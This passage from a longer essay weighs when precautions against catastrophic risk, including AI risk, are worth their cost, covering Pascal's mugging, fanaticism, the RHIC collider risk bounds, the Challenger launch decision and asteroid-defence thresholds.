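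Other work in this area avoids the problem by assuming that money can buy safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a risk of about 1 per cent, the low figure they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation compares a risky AI with one that the payment makes certainly safe, so r is 1. The result is therefore an estimate of what safety is worth, and is little help in working out how much of it people can buy.

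Another model uses computing power instead of national income. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) imagines an AI company whose models improve rapidly over 18 months. The company moves some computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise have had. In the model, this cuts a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. These results imply that r is between a third and a half, but Gan describes them as a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates.

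### Precautions that fail or backfire

An advocate who is unsure whether a precaution will work can use her average expectation for r, but she can't always multiply it by her average probability of catastrophe. Often a danger seems likely because it seems hard to control, and then precautions against it will do little. Suppose she gives equal credence to two theories about AI. On the first, the chance of catastrophe is 19 per cent and safety research would remove 5 per cent of that risk, while on the second, the chance is 1 per cent and research would remove 50 per cent of it. Her overall credence in catastrophe is 10 per cent, and on average she expects research to remove 27.5 per cent of the risk. Multiplying these averages gives a reduction of 2.75 percentage points, but the expected reduction is about 0.7 points.

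Some precautions may make things worse. Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time before each new advance, but as Gan points out, it also prolongs the world's exposure to whatever dangerous models already exist. Nick Bostrom argues that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 30 per cent, the average value of r is zero, and the pause can't be justified on safety grounds however likely catastrophe is.

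Precautions also compete for money. If each of twenty speculative dangers would, on its own, justify spending 5 per cent of national income, paying for all twenty would take all of it. One precaution can also make another less useful, as Shulman and Thornley show with an invented example. An engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and sewage monitoring would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, and the other then lowers it by only a quarter of a point at the same cost.

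A government with a limited budget should therefore begin with the measures that remove the most expected loss per dollar. Even if an advocate shows that her precaution passes the threshold, the government can reasonably fund another measure that removes more loss for the same money. She has grounds to complain if it funds one that removes less.

### What a precaution gives up

The cost of a precaution includes any benefits it delays or prevents. These are small for an AI safety grant but could be enormous for a ban on advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for an AI that raises annual economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent.

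The answer depends mostly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of γ | AI speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
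|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A risk of one in a hundred is worth taking in every case. A risk of one in ten is worth taking only if γ is close to 1 or AI also makes people live much longer. Longer lives matter because they compensate people directly for the risk of dying, whereas someone already rich gains little from more money.

An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent has a good case for spending on safety, but in this model she has no case for giving up AI. The model leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause. Houlden found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is best under some assumptions.

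Bostrom (2026) goes further than Jones in defending large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years of life, the chance would have to be below one in three.

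When Bostrom allows for safety research and for people valuing extra years less the more they have, the best course is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He doesn't recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, but the first calculation shows how much his results rely on very long lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people also care about their children and about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the paper's way of counting the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view.

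Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want AI sooner, since they have less time to wait for it. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who was 58 when he replied, does not want it sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. People of the same age can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the danger.

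The case for slowing down science in general looks weak on current forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that new technology would have to add about 0.12 percentage points to mortality before its dangers outweighed the benefits of science. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply an increase of 0.002 to 0.04 points. This comparison assumes that science will remain as useful as it has been.

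Treating ruin as infinitely bad can't help anyone choose, because it would forbid every option. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that permanent harm is infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. A society can't recover from extinction, but if extinction is infinitely bad, a one in ten chance of it and a one in a billion chance are equally unacceptable. So is any precaution with some small chance of contributing to ruin.

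### When to find out first

Sometimes it is better to learn more about a danger before deciding whether to act. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a drastic precaution costing 12 would prevent it entirely. An advocate thinks the chance of catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 19 per cent, with equal probability, so her credence is 10 per cent. That is below the 12 per cent at which the precaution becomes worthwhile, so she shouldn't take it. But suppose she could learn which figure is right through research costing 1. Half the time she would learn that the chance is 19 per cent, and the precaution would then prevent an expected loss of 19 at a cost of 12, a net gain of 7. The other half of the time she would still not take the precaution and would gain nothing. The research is therefore worth 3.5 on average, which is more than it costs.

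Research is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the precaution cost 0.5 instead of 12, she should take it whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 19 per cent, so she might as well take it now. Cloth masks were a similarly cheap precaution early in the COVID-19 epidemic. Research may also come too late if the catastrophe could happen before the results arrive, so a temporary measure that keeps the drastic option open can be worthwhile.

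When people expect to learn more about a danger, a reversible precaution is safer to try because they can drop it if the danger turns out to be small. Releasing a dangerous technology may be impossible to reverse, but a permanent ban may also be hard to reverse, and people who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later. How fast to adopt a technology also depends on how people will learn. Gan cites economic models in which society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, which favours gradual adoption, and others in which it learns by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

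Bostrom models this kind of learning for AI. In his model, researchers test a system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 20 per cent of the time. These tests can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they still improve the decision because developers can go ahead after a run of passes and wait after repeated failures, which a delay fixed in advance doesn't allow. The tests help only if the people in charge are prepared to wait when a system fails.

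Better evidence about whether safety work succeeds would also reduce what customers have to give up when AI companies make promises about safety and delay. Some reformers want companies to accept both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for how long development may be delayed. Gan argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody can guarantee both without knowing the least that safety work might achieve. An advocate who wants expensive precautions therefore has good reason to ask first for research into r, which is often harder to estimate than the cost.

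### How much depends on unusual values

Most of these arguments don't depend on caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley think the usual argument from future people, that extinction is overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent so many good lives, would justify extreme sacrifices now for minute reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices, so governments can't follow that argument. Shulman and Thornley need to appeal to future generations mainly to justify projects like refuges, where a few survivors could shelter from a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. But if Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

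Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's growth model, if AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2, people with ordinary discounting should accept a 7 per cent risk of extinction. If they care more about the future, this falls to 3 per cent, because they have more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

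Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and that view doesn't require an unusual philosophy. Including it in the model would lower the risk they should accept.

To justify halting AI development, an advocate needs a halt that works, and either a high probability of catastrophe or strong views about what people would gain and lose. Justifying $10 billion for safety research takes much less. Even at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, removing less than a thousandth of the risk would be enough for the programme to pay for itself, before discounting. Someone who rejects the advocate's estimate of ten per cent can therefore still have reason to support the programme, if he thinks the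 research would do some good.

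## Does the case for acting survive when the chance is tiny?

If a $10 billion programme is worth funding to lower the chance of losing every American life by three in a million, then a programme with the same cost is worth funding to lower the chance of a loss a thousand times as large by three in a billion. If there is no limit to how large a loss can be, no chance is too small to act on. Many people feel that this reasoning has gone wrong well before that point, and some think that warnings about AI contain the same mistake.

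### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this caret notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but calculating an expected value requires a probability that the threat is real. One formal method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Magic powers take a long description, so they start out extremely improbable. But 3^^^^3 takes only six characters to write, so raising the threat from a hundred deaths to 3^^^^3 lowers its probability only slightly but vastly increases the expected number of deaths. Someone who wanted to minimise expected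 deaths would therefore have to pay the stranger.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that followed such a method literally. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger promises to bring him 20,000 livres tomorrow. Pascal thinks there might be a one in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, so he refuses.

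The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet as much as one happy day, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days (1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion), while the wallet is worth one. Pascal can't find a mistake in the reasoning, so he hands over the wallet.

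Pascal might have done better to keep lowering his credence as the promises grew, as he did when the mugger was offering money. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to that reasoning. If Pascal's credence fell tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, a larger promise would never make the deal better. But he would need a reason for his credence to fall that fast, however large the promise, and Yudkowsky's example suggests that simplicity alone won't provide one. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal instead to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. This is sensible because the option that looks best is often the one whose value he has overestimated most.

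Paying also encourages more muggers. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen points out that if people paid, con artists claiming to be aliens would end up with the whole world's output. His reply to the mugger would be that he has to keep his money in case a real alien turns up. This is a good reply because it doesn't require abandoning expected value, but it works only if there is a con artist.

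*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity would spend it on bednets that would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The other studies how to build computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance, say one in 10^100, that this research would succeed only because of your donation and would allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the bednets saved a billion people.

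### The devil's offers

Anyone who refuses such gambles must at some point turn down what looks like a bargain, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows with another story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred years. Each swap looks like a bargain because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers your chance of getting them by only a thousandth of what it was. After 693 swaps, you have about an even chance of living beyond tonight. After 50,000, you have less than one chance in 10^21.

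You could accept every exchange. This is *fanaticism*, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and it means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. You could stop at some point, which they call timidity, but then you hold a ticket for which no number of extra years would make up for a slightly lower chance. Or you could say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If you preferred the first ticket to the last, you would pay to get it back, and the devil could start again.

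Being timid seems reasonable when only your own life is at stake. Suppose you value x extra years at x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. You should then accept five exchanges and stop with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. No number of years would justify a sixth exchange, because 100,000 years already have more than 99.9 per cent of the value of any larger number.

Diminishing value seems much less reasonable when other people's lives are at stake, since the millionth person rescued from a flood matters as much as the first. If additional lives do add less and less value, what you should do can also depend on the number of people you can't affect. Suppose N billion good lives are ever lived, and their total value is N/(N + 10). You can add a billion good lives for certain, or take a one in ten chance of adding 20 billion. If 5 billion good lives would exist anyway,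 you should choose the certain billion. If 15 billion would, you should gamble. So a new estimate of the population of ancient Egypt could change what you should do today. Wilkinson thinks this is a worse problem than fanaticism.

Wilkinson also has an argument like the devil's. Saving 10 billion people with a probability of 99.9999 per cent seems better than saving one for certain, and saving vastly more people with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Wilkinson concedes that you could refuse one of these steps without giving up much. He puts more weight on his arguments about remote events and about the abrupt changes in judgement that a rule rejecting fanaticism has to make over small differences in probability.

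He answers those who find fanaticism absurd by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. In another, many thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These studies may help explain why warnings of a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe make so little impression. They are weaker evidence about a chance of one in 10^100, because we know that ignoring a 1 per cent chance is a mistake from seeing such losses happen, and nobody has comparable experience of chances that small.

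### Ignoring very small chances

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. If Pascal ignored any chance below one in a million, for example, he would keep his wallet.

Monton's reason is that we only live once. Expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble so often that wins and losses average out, but no one lives long enough for the mugger's gamble to do so. If a different mugger made Pascal the offer every second for 80 years, and each independently had a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word, the chance that even one would keep it would be about one in four million.

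Wilkinson finds this persuasive for decisions about your own life. For moral decisions, he replies that how the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, so wins and losses could average out between them. But they average out only if the gambles are independent. If positronium computers are impossible, every donation to research on them is wasted, however many people donate.

Ignoring every chance below a cut-off creates other problems. If the cut-off is one in a million, a chance of saving ten people that is slightly above it would count for more than a chance of saving everyone that is slightly below it. The result also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance of happening this century has about a one in 37 million chance of happening on any particular day, so someone who considered each day separately would ignore it.

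Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids the second difficulty. You arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best and use those at each extreme, such as the worst and best millionth, only to break ties. The chances of extinction on different days then count together. But under this version, you still shouldn't spend a penny to prevent a one in two million chance of extinction. They reject it as well, because it is an extreme form of timidity.

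In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) wants a rule that requires people to take ordinary good gambles but lets them decline the mugger's. He also wants it to apply to real choices. For example, Bostrom once estimated that the future might hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, which implies that a 10^-30 chance of saving them is worth more than almost anything anyone could do for people alive today. Tarsney thinks taking such a chance should be optional.

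His rule forbids an option only if another one *stochastically dominates* it. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone would object to this rule, but it seems too weak. Suppose you can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving four. The gamble saves two people on average, but it doesn't dominate, because it gives a worse chance of saving at least one.

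Tarsney's solution is to count the good you don't control as well. If you care about the total amount of good in the world, you should consider the chance of reaching each possible total, and you don't know what the total would be without you. This uncertainty blurs the difference between saving one person and saving none. If your uncertainty about the number of good lives follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with fairly long tails, then the even chance of saving four people dominates saving one for certain once your best guess is off by more than about 1.6 lives on average, so you have to take it. A one in a billion chance of saving 2 billion people also saves two on average, but it dominates only if your guess is off by more than about 1.25 billion lives. For a 10^-30 chance, the error would have to be at least about 10^30 lives, however many people were at stake.

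This distinguishes ordinary gambles from the mugger's without an arbitrary cut-off. But someone with no idea how many people will live in the far future may well be uncertain by more than 1.25 billion lives, and the rule would then require her to take the one-in-a-billion gamble. The right choice would also depend on how unsure she is about distant times and places, a problem rather like the one timid people face with ancient Egypt. Tarsney accepts that this seems implausible at first, but defends it.

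The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would rather not choose between these theories. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside when it gives bad results, having managed without it for most of history. Most people would probably treat the mugger this way. The danger is that a listener who dislikes an advocate's conclusion can claim that the theory has broken down. The listener would need a better reason to reject the $10 billion programme, which can be justified by the lives of Americans now alive.

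### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Physicists faced a real case of this kind in 1999 and 2000, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people worried that it would make "killer strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until they had consumed the Earth. There were convincing theoretical reasons to think that they couldn't exist or that the collider couldn't make them.

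Two groups of physicists also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper limits on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Wit Busza and three colleagues based their limit on the Moon's survival, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions there for 4.5 billion years. Arnon Dar and two colleagues based theirs on how often stars explode. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied limits like these by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

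| Source of the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe over ten years | Highest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions, first draft | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

In their first draft, Busza's group wrote that even a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent criticised it, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Dar's group claimed that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million. Their limit therefore allowed a better than even chance that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time.

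Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could be far lower, and the theoretical arguments suggest that it was, so the figures don't mean that the collider could be expected to kill 60,000 people. He criticized physicists and commentators for presenting the astronomical evidence as reassuring enough by itself, and his multiplication shows that it wasn't.

He also asked what limit would be low enough. To be consistent with official policy on radiation, he argued, the risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10^-15 a year, even if future generations count for nothing. With 6 billion people alive, that is about six expected deaths every million years. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, had apparently been less strict. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the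 first bomb test if the chance of its igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million. (Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.)

A calculation probably can't establish a risk as low as 10^-15, because the calculation might be wrong. Ord made this point in a paper with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the risk is one in 10,000 if they have. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times what they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A more precise calculation from the same theory would barely help. A second argument with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong would lower the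 overall risk to little more than one in a billion. So it mattered that the collider's defenders could argue both from theory and from the Moon's survival.

But the result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the physicists are mistaken, and the figure of one in 10,000 is a guess. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. One could also use the argument against almost anything, since chemists might be wrong about why a new battery won't set fire to the oceans. To avoid having to act on every such story, you need a reason to take this one more seriously. The worry about the collider at least involved a specific mechanism that physicists could examine.

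Kent now takes a similar view. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk should be weighed by its impact as well as its probability. He still thinks he was right. A limit of 2 in 100,000 allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive and, very roughly, 10^13 if future people count. But he adds that Pascal's mugging is a real problem. He says that before we let a large expected value influence us, we should be able to bound the probability and impact of the hypothesis behind it, and should look for other hypotheses that matter as much.

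Kent then argues for research in his own field. He thinks there is about a 1 per cent chance that physics beyond quantum theory will lead to much more powerful computers in the medium term, and that it would be better for humans to discover such physics before AI does. Even a chance a thousand times smaller would justify the research, he argues, unless the mugging problem means that the impact should be heavily discounted. That is a large exception, and he doesn't claim to know whether it applies.

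### The risk and one person's effect on it

Brookhaven could have removed any risk its collider posed by not turning it on. Someone who worries about AI can't remove the risk that way. Even if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, she may have only a tiny chance of preventing it.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that people often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that they can affect it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but this is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. So it isn't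 enough to reply, as the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* does, that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is an ordinary sort of probability. A person choosing a career also needs to know how much difference she would make.

Thornley thinks most of his readers could make enough difference. He says they are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weak, since the same is probably true of many millions of others, including people who want AI developed faster.

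On LessWrong, one reader of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* replied that people who cite a high risk are usually talking about what society should do, and that society can do a great deal. Another argued that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose a movement of 10,000 equal contributors lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each contributor lowers it by one in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, each saves 800 lives in expectation, and the whole movement saves 8 million.

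This is a serious problem for anyone who ignores small probabilities. If each contributor applied a cut-off of one in a million, none of them would contribute, and the 8 million expected lives would be lost. Monton could reply that they should decide as a group, but people join a movement individually.

A one in 10 million chance is also a billion times larger than Pascal's chance of being paid. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares this kind of work to voting, which few people would call a mugging. Suppose 10 million other people vote in an election, and the winning margin is equally likely to be anything up to a million votes either way. One more vote then has about a one in two million chance of changing the result. If the better candidate would make each of the country's 20 million people $100 better off, the expected benefit of that vote is about $1,000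 in total.

Voting is easier to assess in some ways, though. A voter knows which candidate her vote helps, but safety researchers disagree about which of their projects would backfire. A 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm instead of good would reduce the expected benefit from 800 lives to 160. The average contribution may also overstate what one more person would add. If the first thousand contributors have already done the most useful work, the next one may achieve much less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

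A contributor also needs to care about other people, because her own chance of dying falls by only one in 10 million, which is worth about a dollar to her at the usual value of a statistical life. But she doesn't need to care about 10^52 future people. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Wilkinson cites, estimated in 2019 that donors could prevent the death of a young child for about $3,700 by paying for bednets. At that price, saving 800 lives would cost about $3 million, far more than most people can give away. If the movement's effect were a thousand times smaller, though, she could do as much good by donating $3,000 for bednets instead.

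## Given the same probability, do the public and its institutions recommend something different?

Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one may kill them. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hardly anyone finds either practice odd, so most people have no general objection to acting on something that is probably false.

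Price used the phrase "big bang, low bar" for cold fusion, where the mistake to avoid was missing an opportunity. Here he applies it to dangers. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people accept this principle but forget it in public arguments, and he wants a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation" to remind them.

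The principle follows from the formula for the threshold probability, C/(rL), which falls as the loss L grows. But the principle leaves out the cost C, which raises the threshold. This omission matters little when deciding whether to investigate a danger, because C is usually small, but much more when deciding whether to ground a spacecraft or halt an industry.

### The shuttle managers and their engineers

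On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather the night before had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in its booster rockets, to fail. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned their managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly.

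Thiokol's managers at first agreed with their engineers and recommended a delay. On a conference call, NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and his colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked when they wanted him to launch, "next April?" The managers then overruled the engineers.

According to Price, NASA's management told the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but they were too few to settle who was right, because even at the engineers' figure the chance of 24 safe flights was almost four in five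 (0.99²⁴). By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Mulloy's objection was reasonable in one respect, since NASA would never have flown if it had refused every launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. But the engineers were only asking it to wait for warmer weather. Suppose the cold added one percentage point to the risk. A disaster would have cost about $2.07 billion, counting seven lives at $10 million each and perhaps $2 billion for a new shuttle, so waiting was worth about $21 million. A few days' delay would probably have cost less. The engineers evidently thought the cold added far more than one point, so even a manager who only half trusted them should have waited.

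### Price and *Nature*

Price tells this story because he thinks the journal *Nature* made a similar mistake. In June 2023 it published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial described warnings about extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

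Price says *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out a catastrophe from AI, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley think there might be one. He doesn't claim that there will be. Because wrongly dismissing the danger would be so much worse than wrongly investigating it, he thinks people who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it. He says anyone who calls this unfair hasn't understood risk management.

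*Nature*'s best defence is that the editorial was mainly about attention, which is limited, and that some harms from AI are already happening. Price accepts that time and money are limited. He replies that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may restrict what they can do later. (The journal did print a letter on this theme from Price and a colleague, Matthew Connolly.)

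Price also considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the difference is one of degree. It is still a large difference, because Boisjoly and his colleagues were warning about a part they knew well, in weather they could measure, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Russell fears. Price concedes that the expertise was unusually clear-cut in the shuttle case.

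Price responds to the Pascal's mugging objection with the familiar point that the probabilities people give for catastrophe from AI are far from tiny. However, the survey he cites covered people who already worked on the risks of AI and could be expected to give high numbers.

Price's suggested level of safety is wrong, or at least hasty. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. By his own principle, the limit should be far lower. If one in 10 million is acceptable for a plane carrying 200 people, the equivalent for 8 billion people is about one in 400 trillion. Almost no important technology could meet that standard, and neither could a decision to do without one. People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, so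 a limit on acceptable risk must depend partly on what they get in return.

### When asteroids were funny

Proposals to defend the Earth from asteroids once met with the kind of reception that Price complains of. Scientists who began studying the danger in the 1970s "were greeted in Congress by giggles", the science journalist Leon Jaroff told Time. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalls that people would laugh and ask when the last impact had been. By 2000 this reaction was known as the "giggle factor". France (2000), a US Air Force officer, writes in *Planetary Defense: Eliminating the Giggle Factor* that even the keenest supporters of the work sometimes chuckled about it, as they never would about epidemics or genocide.

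The laughter had little to do with the estimates. France quotes a 1 in 20,000 chance that an American would die because of an asteroid or comet, about the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash. The average risk was that high because a very rare impact could kill hundreds of millions of people. George Brown, a congressman who favoured the work, opened a 1993 hearing by admitting that members tended to be sceptical. In remarks preserved by Morrison, he said that none of their friends, relatives or constituents had ever been killed by an asteroid.

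In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed Spaceguard, a survey to find most of the dangerous asteroids more than a kilometre across. It would have cost about $300 million over 25 years, including six new telescopes. NASA bought no telescopes and provided less than $1 million. If each of about 260 million Americans had a 1 in 20,000 lifetime risk of being killed by an asteroid, asteroids would kill roughly 170 Americans a year on average. Even at $7 million per life, the lowest value Shulman and Thornley used, Spaceguard would have covered its yearly cost by preventing about one in a hundred of those deaths.

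Finding an asteroid saves lives only if someone can then deflect it or move people out of its way, so one in a hundred was not guaranteed. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 has since fallen a long way, largely because astronomers found most of the big asteroids and none was on course to hit. Spaceguard's supporters were still right to want the search.

Political interest grew after events that people could see. An asteroid that passed close by without warning in 1989 led Congress to ask for the workshop. Congress asked for another report after people watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter in 1994. That collision was good evidence that large impacts still happen, but it barely changed the chance of one on Earth. Funding came more slowly, and in 2000 a British task force found that NASA was years behind schedule in finding dangerous objects and was spending only $2 million a year, according to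 the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects asteroid observations and warns governments of possible impacts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan how to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) lists when each kind of action should begin.

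| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 per cent threshold as a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late, and as "a probability figure that individuals and governments can comprehend". These reasons are sensible, but they concern the audience more than expected value. The same threshold applies to a 60-metre asteroid that could wreck a city and a 10-kilometre one that could end civilisation, though the threshold for the second should be far lower.

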